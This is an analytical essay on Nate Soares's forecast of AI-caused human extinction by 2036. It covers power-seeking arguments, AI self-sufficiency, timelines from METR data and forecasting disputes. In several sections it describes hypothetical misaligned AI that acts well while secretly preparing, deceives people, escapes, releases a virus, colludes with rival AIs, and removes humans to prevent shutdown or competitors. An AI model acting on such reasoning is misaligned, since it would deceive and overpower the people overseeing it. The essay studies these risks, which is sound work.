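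In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are chosen at random, and still finds the case for catastrophe incomplete. An AI that settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer any plan. More plans begin by gaining options, which favours seeking power, but Gallow also finds a bias in the other direction. Getting rid of people might reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

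Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has at least some truth, but may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring. For example, a laboratory would be more useful than a newspaper to an AI that wants new materials, but less useful to one that wants to change people's minds. This difficulty in ranking options matters less for an AI that could have both. Control over practically everything would rank near the top for almost any ambitious goal, and a superintelligence is the only kind of agent that might be able to achieve it.

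Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a narrower objection, based on timing. They argue that abandoning a goal does not make an AI fail to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. Their objection concerns what rationality requires, so training could still produce an AI that guards its goals, especially if the AI plans ahead and cares now about future results, such as how many primes it will find next year.

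The philosophers have shown that a takeover doesn't follow merely from an AI having goals. But the book describes an AI with ambitious goals and no concern for people, and they haven't shown that such an AI would leave people in charge.

### Removal and side effects

TechSpot reports that in the October interview Soares described two ways such an AI could cause extinction: it might kill people deliberately because they are obstacles, or people might simply die as machines reshape the planet.

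People would be obstacles because they could try to shut the AI down or build a competing one. The competitor is probably the more lasting threat. An AI that has copied itself onto thousands of computers would lose little if people switched off any one of them, but people who have built one superintelligence can build another with different goals and similar abilities. This gives the AI a reason to keep advanced chips away from people, but not necessarily to kill them. An AI able to kill eight billion people could probably take over the chip factories instead. Killing people is the better choice for it only if leaving them alive would hinder its goals more than killing them would, and if it doesn't mind their deaths.

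An AI could kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, without any conflict. Yudkowsky compares this to builders putting up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap, though they have nothing against the ants (Newport, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*). The Argument gives examples of projects that would be fatal to people, such as using the oxygen in the atmosphere for something other than breathing, or running industry that gives off a lot of waste heat.

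The second example follows from simple physics. Civilisation uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an industry started at today's level and doubled its energy use every year, then after just under 13 years it would give off heat as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the Sun, and the planet would become tens of degrees hotter. Mines and power stations would presumably have taken over much of the farmland before then. So an AI could make the Earth too hot to live on without meaning to, but it would first need an industry thousands of times larger than ours.

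### What it takes to do without people

Soares told Thompson that the real question is not how an AI would kill us but "how does it become self-sufficient?" An AI that killed everyone today would lose its electricity soon afterwards. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, debate when this will change. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, defines self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep itself going, and increase its own numbers, if every human died. Timothy B. Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Such an AI would need:

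- Power stations and a grid that machines can run and repair.
- Chips, which means mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching circuits on it. Much of the necessary skill exists only in people's heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.
- Robots to do the physical work. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful.
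- Mines, factories and transport for all the parts that the power stations, chips and robots require. If a job at a mine in Chile is too hard for a robot, somebody has to be in Chile to do it.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% even within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He has seen working robots spread slowly. Six years ago he saw delivery robots carrying lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though as far as he knows they didn't need a major breakthrough. He would allow another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to the hundred million or more that a self-sufficient AI might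 need.

Cotra replies that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. A very capable AI could also relearn lost skills from textbooks and by trial and error. Companies already want more chips than factories can make, which gives them a strong reason to automate chip production.

How soon an AI could do without people depends heavily on how fast robot production grows. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output annually, they will have made about 20 million in ten years. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people, so annual doubling would barely produce enough robots in a decade, even if each could replace a person and none wore out. Daniel Kokotajlo expects much faster growth. In Luisa Rodriguez's account of his views,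 superintelligent systems create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments did to make weapons in wartime. Experienced workers ran the wartime factories, and the government wanted the weapons, whereas an AI would have to get the factory owners to cooperate. The owners might do so gladly if robots were profitable, and people would then build most of what the AI needed in order to do without them.

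Cotra also thinks an AI might not need many robots, because it could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find such a method, but suspects it could take decades. Much of the disagreement about speed depends on this possibility, and nobody has good evidence either way.

### What the chess argument establishes

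People often ask Soares how exactly a superintelligence would win, and his comparison with Magnus Carlsen is an answer to them. Chess ratings make it precise:

weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

A chess player rated 1,600 points below Magnus Carlsen can expect to score about one point in 10,000 games against him. We know this even though we can't predict his moves. Anyone who could reliably predict them would play as well as he does. A player can therefore be sure of losing without knowing how, and the lack of a detailed account of how AI would defeat us is no evidence that we are safe.

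The chess analogy assumes that the AI is playing against us, which depends on its goals, and that greater intelligence is enough to win from the AI's starting position. Chess ratings come from games in which both sides begin with the same pieces. If Carlsen started without his queen and both rooks, a good club player would beat him. Humanity starts with the armies, factories and power stations, and the AI depends on humans for electricity.

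Intelligence may also be less useful where facts take time to gather. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, 10 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting on experiments. Thinking infinitely fast would shorten it by only 20%. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, or run more of them at once, but nobody knows how many weeks this would save.

According to The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares also point to how easily a modern military would defeat an army from the 1800s, and to human dominance over other animals. The soldiers of the 1800s were presumably about as intelligent as today's. They would lose to better weapons, which took generations of research and industry to develop. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, but that dominance took many thousands of years to establish. Both examples make it plausible that a large enough lead decides the result, but they do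 not show how quickly an AI could gain one.

The chess comparison makes things look too easy for people, because both players know when a game has begun and the pieces can't change sides. An AI could behave well while it prepared, and it could get people to help it by hiring, persuading or deceiving them. The Argument's reviewer finds this part of the book the most convincing. She compares humanity to young children who try to trick a parent, not realising that the superglue on their hands gives them away. She also doubts that people would follow even a perfect containment plan, since so many already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it.

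The story in the middle of the book describes one possible course of events. The escaped AI looks for many ways to gain power, and it releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancer, knowing that people will turn to AI for cures. People therefore come to depend more on the AI while it still depends on them. Gioino reports that Soares described the quicker escape he expects in reality as "an intelligence explosion". That could quickly make an AI far more intelligent, but it would not by itself produce mines or power stations. His own question about self-sufficiency is therefore a good reason to doubt that everything would happen so fast.

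### Whether rival AIs would protect people

Some people hope that other AIs would stop any AI that tried to take over. Several companies are building powerful AIs, which may have different goals. If one began to seize power, the others would stand to lose and might notice sooner than any human could. This hope is reasonable if at least one of the strongest AIs is loyal to people, or if developers can reward AIs for reporting one another.

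Rivalry among AIs is less reassuring if none of them cares about people. In the 1880s the European powers were rivals who watched one another closely, yet they agreed at a conference on rules for dividing up Africa. Africans had no seat there, and the rivalry did not protect them. A group of AIs might similarly lose less by sharing the world than by fighting over it. OpenAI's agents helped one another in July, which is some reason for concern. But they came from one company and were working on similar tasks, so this is weak evidence of how AIs with conflicting goals would act. Rivalry could delay a takeover or give people a warning, but by itself it gives no AI a reason to keep humans alive.

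### Whether an AI would spare people

An AI that went on to use the whole solar system could leave the Earth to people and lose very little, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's answer is that someone with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77, about the same fraction, merely because he would never miss it. This is correct but limited, since many rich people do give money to strangers because they care about them at least a little. An AI would also begin on Earth, and until it had industry elsewhere, sparing the planet would mean giving up nearly everything within its reach.

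In the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers whether an AI might care about humans even slightly. He gives the example of horses, which lost most of their economic value but are still around because some people like them. He agrees that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would not kill them. But it would have to enjoy them more than whatever else it could make from the same matter, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to build an AI like that.

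In the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. They add that an AI with all human values at a low weight might satisfy its other goals first and then use what was left to treat people well, but an AI with only some human values might keep people and alter them to suit its own preferences, or copy their minds into a computer and abandon them there.

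People survive in some of these bad futures. An AI might have to care about people in just the right way for them to flourish, but much cruder preferences would keep some of them alive, such as wanting to study them or disliking the destruction of things that are hard to replace. Yudkowsky and Soares think it's unlikely that an AI would keep even a few happy humans in a "terrarium", but that depends on their judgement about which preferences training would produce.

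Another hope is that the AI would trade with people, which does not require it to care about them. Econlib's *ai and comparative advantage* illustrates this with a master weaver who is better than an apprentice at every task, including winding yarn. The master still leaves the winding to the apprentice because it would take time away from weaving. Suppose that in one hour an AI can design 1,000 parts or inspect 100 machines, while a person can design one part or inspect one machine. The AI gives up 10 designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person five designs for an inspection, both are better off.

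The calculation assumes the AI cannot just take what the person has. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that people need guarantees for their property before trade can protect them. In its example, people can make a hundred cat videos a day for an AI, and the AI has only that one day to use their resources. The resources are worth so much more to it than the videos that it would try to seize them even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. Trade also does not ensure people earn enough to live on. If the land that feeds a person would produce more as a solar farm, the AI could outbid them for it. After engines arrived, horses could still do some work, but most could no longer earn enough to cover their feed.

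### Losing control without dying out

Several of these arguments support a conclusion short of extinction. Carlsmith's well-known version, which Thorstad sets out, ends with humanity permanently losing power over its future, which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. TechSpot mentions Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% alongside Soares's forecast, but Hinton's estimate is for AI seizing control, so it isn't directly comparable to a probability that everyone dies.

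If its assumptions hold, the chess argument shows that people would lose a conflict with an AI, but they could lose without going extinct. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to stop people from interfering, which it could do by ruling them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for extinction also requires that the AI can manage without human workers and has no reason to keep anyone alive.

An AI might take control long before it could do without people. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and humans with cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. He hopes people would refuse, but thinks such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers cost-effectively. He expects it to need tens of millions of workers. Cotra would like researchers to track how many people AI depends on, because once that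 number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a few people it had threatened or won over.

During that period the AI would have a practical reason to keep at least its workers alive. If it took control in 2033 and needed humans until 2040, people would still be alive in October 2036. Soares's answer to Thompson would have been wrong, although people would already have lost the power to stop the AI.

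## From a conditional claim to better-than-even odds within ten years

The book's thesis is what Yudkowsky and Soares term an easy call, and it includes no date. An engineer can be certain that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, but to predict when it will collapse, she also has to know what traffic uses the road. To answer Thompson, Soares also had to make a hard call about when somebody will build a superintelligence.

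### Arrival and lethality

The forecast is easiest to examine as the product of two probabilities:

chance that everyone dies by October 2036 = arrival chance × lethality

The arrival chance is the probability that somebody builds a superintelligence early enough in the decade for it to kill everyone before the decade ends. Lethality is the probability that it does so if somebody builds one that early. The formula leaves out nuclear war, natural disasters and anything a weaker AI might do.

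Soares gave Thompson neither number, so the figures here are illustrations. If superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone once it arrived, its chance of arriving within ten years has to exceed about 53% for the overall chance of extinction to pass 50%. If the chance of arrival is 80%, the chance that it would then kill everyone has to exceed 62.5%. Someone who puts arrival at 80% but the chance of extinction after arrival at 10% ends up with an overall chance of 8%. Someone who accepts the whole book and puts the chance of extinction after arrival at 95%, but gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving in time, gets 28.5%.

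The words "early enough" matter because an AI may need years before it can do without human workers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a superintelligence exists by October 2029, a 75% chance that one exists by October 2035, and a 90% chance that it would kill everyone once it no longer needed them. If it needs one year to become self-sufficient, the chance of extinction by October 2036 is about 68%. If it needs seven years, only a superintelligence built by October 2029 would be self-sufficient by then, and the chance falls to 36%. Two people who agree about AI's goals and its date of arrival could therefore still answer Thompson differently if they disagree about how soon robots could take over work such as mining.

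### How the forecast allows for a halt

If governments stopped the development of superintelligence, they would lower the chance that it arrives within the decade, but not the chance that it kills everyone if it does arrive. If those chances are 85% and 90% without a halt, the chance of extinction is about 77%. A 25% chance of a halt that lasts the whole decade would lower the chance of arrival to 64% and the chance of extinction to 57%. Soares can therefore think extinction is more likely than not without thinking it's inevitable.

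His forecast also implies that he doubts governments will bring about a lasting halt. On the same figures, if he thought a halt had more than about a 35% chance, he would have had to give Thompson a number below 50%.

Five years earlier, he had little faith in such warnings. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review of a report by Joe Carlsmith, Soares (2021) predicted that if an AI failure gave the world a warning, the world would "squander it completely". His example was the coronavirus pandemic. It had cost ten trillion dollars, but he did not expect governments even to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith answered that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions. He thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, research bans and threats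 of war would follow. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but doubted that it would happen, because an AI able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone. His hopeful reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests that he now sees more value in small warnings.

Most published forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive assume that nobody halts its development. The overall chance that it arrives by a given date is therefore the forecast's probability for that date multiplied by the chance of no halt.

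### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued, the horizon would be:

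27 hours × 2^(months since November 2026 ÷ 3.6)

This gives about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks, and about 2,700 hours after two years, or well over a year of full-time work.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's doubling time that would shift the date on which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

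The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The easier stretch is below half an hour, so it exaggerates the early progress in METR's trend but not the recent gains.

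A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble the work that would produce a superintelligence. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as it can for METR's long tasks. METR also set some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably closer to these tasks than to repairing a program.

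Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half of growth at METR's rate. If ability on real work stayed that far behind, the delay would matter little over a decade, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026, so the lag is lengthening. If that continues, superintelligence could easily arrive after 2036.

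### When AI speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion would affect Soares's forecast mainly by bringing the date forward. If AI's capability doubles in the next 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because better AIs do better research, the doublings will take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. Any number of them would fit within two years. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy ideas have already been found, the first three will take nearly five years. Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder.

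METR spent 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, trying to measure this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

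Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently the training methods use it. AI research speeds up only the methods, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. In a simple economic model in which people and computers matter equally, research obeys this rule:

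pace of better methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its old path, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Because each new idea is also harder to find than the last, Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times the labour, equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

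The match between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and the square-root rule is a convenient assumption. If experiments limit research more than that rule implies, further speed-ups will need much more computing power.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, which is a reason for caution. Having grown so fast, the share could reach nearly all the work within a year or two, or it could stall if the easiest quarter of the work came first.

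Soares can't have cited METR's findings about Anthropic in support of his October forecast, because Gioino's article on the interview appeared on 27 October, nine days before METR's assessment. But the findings fit a view he already held in 2021. According to a summary of his reply to Carlsmith, he said that by the time AI contributes significantly to AI progress, "you're squarely in the endgame". He thought AI's help might determine whether this last stage took three months or three years, but that how well people had prepared for it would matter more.

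### Forecasts of the date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, reacted strongly to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, in effect a superintelligence, will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

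They used several methods:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated gives late 2027.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

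These methods draw on much the same facts about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR's estimate of the acceleration is wrong, several of the dates are wrong too. Even with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster, the full model had also put the chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues took the surprise as a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but it is also a reason to trust the model less.

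The group has changed its dates repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, three months before the big revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported almost no change. They also admitted that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

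Their record is better than these revisions suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's 2025 scenario, and later raised the figure to roughly 75%. If events take a third longer than predicted, that would make a forecast for 2027 wrong but hardly affect one for 2036.

Others have moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes a wave of revisions in which the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI all day at work sees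 nothing of the kind and asks whether Patel has a real job in which he does the same. Patel replies that he has long argued that the models' inability to learn on the job makes them less useful.

Patel reports that Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. If superintelligence comes no sooner than full automation, Erdil's dates imply a chance below 50% that it arrives by 2036. Someone who accepts those dates can't reach Soares's forecast, even if they think superintelligence is certain to cause extinction.

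Past forecasts give some guidance about whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, though not by much. Eighteen months is a short test, and predicting benchmark scores differs from predicting superintelligence. Still, the evidence of late 2026 makes it quite defensible to put the chance of superintelligence by the mid-2030s above 53% if nobody halts development, and Soares is no longer an outlier on timing.

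### What Soares said in 2021

Soares's review of Carlsmith's report is the best guide to how he thinks about the rest of the calculation. Carlsmith divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true. Soares gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
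| Building advanced AI that makes plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
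| All six | 5% | 69% |

In a shorter, three-step version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected both totals were too low. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Timing explains very little of the gap between their estimates. If Carlsmith had accepted Soares's 85% for the top row and changed nothing else, his total would have risen only from 5% to 7%. They mostly disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would regain control after things went wrong.

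Soares wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having "more time than I expect". According to the summary of his replies, he would have given much better odds of survival if advanced AI came after 2070.

In 2021, Soares made two 95% estimates about the danger, which multiply to about 90%. If he still holds them, his October forecast implies a chance above 55% that the AI arrives within ten years. He gave no ten-year figure in 2021, saying only that he would not be shocked to hear that some group was on the brink in 2 years, or in 10 or 20. Spreading his 85% chance of arrival by 2070 evenly over the 49 years would put about 17% in each decade. He would not have spread it evenly, but the comparison suggests that the news since 2021 has changed his dates much more than his view of the danger, which had little room to rise. The comparison is rough because his 2021 numbers were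 for people permanently losing power, which doesn't require everyone to be dead by a given year.

### The objection to multiplying many steps

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method. People like to seem reasonable, so they avoid extreme probabilities for each step. If they give every step about 50%, six steps yield less than 2% and three yield 12.5%, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about an even chance at each of six hurdles and arrived at a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

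The arithmetic was correct, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chance of clearing the fourth should be far better than even. Soares argues that AI forecasts have the same problem. If the first few steps of a story have already happened, whoever wrote it probably understood something, and the remaining steps become more likely.

He also showed how the choice of steps can favour the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving.

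Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability, which you find by multiplying. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions, since a fairly careless research community could still solve an easy problem. He thought the argument for catastrophe fundamentally has at least two separate stages, because AI has to happen and we all have to die as a result.

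Dividing the forecast into arrival and lethality creates only two stages, so the multi-stage fallacy affects it little. Defaulting to moderate probabilities can still distort the answer. A reader who guesses 50% for each factor gets 25% without using any evidence about AI.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog's 2025 criticism of the book is a good test of Soares's complaint. He put the chance that people build superintelligent agents at 90%, that ordinary training fails to align them at 30%, that researchers also fail to align them in some other way at 30%, that no warning leads people to stop in time at 40%, and that the AI is able to kill everyone at 80%. The product is 2.6%. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than he expected, so the other methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the chance that those methods fail from 30% to 70% brings his total to 6%. The risk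 more than doubles but is still far below Soares's figure, so the multi-stage fallacy accounts for only part of their disagreement.

### Comparing the estimates

News stories often line up such percentages as if they answered one question. They differ in the event, the deadline and what they assume.

| Who, and when | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, October 2026 | Humanity does not have a decade | October 2036 | Above 50% |
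| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Soares, 2021 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | At least 77% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | The same | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power | Within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
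| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | Doom from misaligned AI | None | 2.6% |

Each of these estimates includes a judgment about how likely a superintelligence is to be built, whereas the book's thesis assumes that one has been. Comparing "everyone dies" with the researchers' 5% therefore exaggerates the disagreement between them.

Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is the only other person in the table who gives a ten-year deadline. If he puts the arrival chance at 80%, his minimum corresponds to a lethality of 12.5%. Because Anthropic reports a rapid acceleration, he and Soares probably disagree more about lethality than about dates. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, though, so his actual estimate could be much higher.

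The researchers disagree with Soares about both factors. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the combined answers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. That implies a chance below 50% by 2036. Multiplying it by the 5% chance that the median respondent gave to an extremely bad outcome from such AI yields less than 2.5% for the decade. The survey predates nearly all the evidence on acceleration, so the 2047 estimate is probably outdated, though the lethality figure has aged less.

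The tournament's deadline was 2100, so slow progress alone can't explain the superforecasters' answer. If they gave superintelligence even odds of arriving by then, their 0.38% estimate for extinction would imply a lethality below 1%. They underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a good reason to discount their dates. That error is weaker evidence that they are wrong about extinction, because nobody has scored them on anything similar. For Bentham's Bulldog, the disagreement is almost entirely about lethality, since he gives superintelligence a 90% chance.

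Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about dates, though Patel mentions another important disagreement, over how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones seem nice. The evidence of late 2026 has narrowed the range of opinion on when superintelligence will arrive far more than on how likely it is to kill everyone. Someone who already expects superintelligence by 2030 will not raise their estimate of extinction from 8% to 50% because of more data on how fast models improve.

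### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike because they can calculate orbits. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so a forecaster has only judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expressing this judgement as a percentage makes speculation look more precise than it is.

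Forecasters also can't build up a record at predicting extinction, since nobody would be left to score a correct forecast. An incorrect one would be hard to score too. Suppose you equally trust two forecasters, one who gives extinction by October 2036 a 60% chance and one who gives it 2%. If everyone is alive then, your trust in the second should rise from 50%, but only to about 71%, because the first also thought survival quite possible. So even if Soares is badly wrong about the danger, survival over the next ten years would be only modest evidence against his forecast.

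One reply is that people still have to judge the risk even if they refuse to give a number. A government that lets companies keep building more powerful AI is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. Giving a number lets other people see what someone believes and find out where they disagree. Without the six probabilities, Soares and Carlsmith might have spent their time arguing about dates, which explained very little of their disagreement.

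The complaint also applies more strongly to estimates of lethality than to estimates of arrival. Forecasters can check their views on timing every few months, and Todd and the AI Futures Project have both published accounts of their own mistakes. They have no comparable test for lethality. Experiments on today's models provide only indirect evidence about it, which is why people who have read the same evidence still give answers from below 1% to above 90%.

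Soares claims little precision for his forecast. He told Thompson how things look to him, and in 2021 he called his figures "very quick-and-dirty". His "more than 50%" is one well-informed person's judgement rather than a measurement, and it is too rough to justify choosing one policy over another because it lowers his figure from 57% to 54%. But a rough number may be enough for a decision that depends only on whether the risk is far above what people accept from other technologies. A nuclear regulator who believed a reactor had an 8% chance of exploding within ten years would shut it down without waiting for colleagues to settle whether the true figure was 50%.

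## The call to halt general-purpose AI development

Soares thinks the danger is great enough that governments should stop AI development now, without waiting for a better estimate of the risk. In the October interview he called for a halt to training general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can handle nearly any kind of task. He would let work continue on narrower uses, and Tech Times UK gives cancer research and safer self-driving cars as examples.

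### What exactly would stop

Gioino reports that Soares wants nations to treat a rogue superintelligence as "at least on par with nuclear weapons". Soares considers it more dangerous, because a nuclear weapon can't escape or make itself more explosive. The United States has struck Iranian uranium enrichment sites because they could lead to a bomb, and Soares thinks a country should take superintelligence just as seriously. He could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if people there were trying to build a superintelligence and had "a real chance of doing so". When Thompson asked Soares what he would fund with an unlimited budget, Soares said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop supplying chips.

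News reports differ on what he wants to halt. Tech Times UK and IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) both say it is general-purpose AI. *前谷歌工程师：估计AI十年内导致人类灭绝机率逾五成* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that he wants to pause the training of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at all mental work. Gioino mentions only superintelligence.

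A halt to training general-purpose AI would immediately stop the main work of OpenAI and Anthropic, since ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose systems. A ban on superintelligence alone would let both companies keep training until somebody judged that the next model would be too capable, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This is presumably why Soares wants to stop general-purpose training even though superintelligence is what he fears. His remark about air strikes applies only to data centres with a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

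### How a halt could work

MIRI's technical governance team has written a detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the text of a possible treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who belong to that team, defend the plan in a conference paper with the same title. Soares gave them feedback, but he did not necessarily endorse the details.

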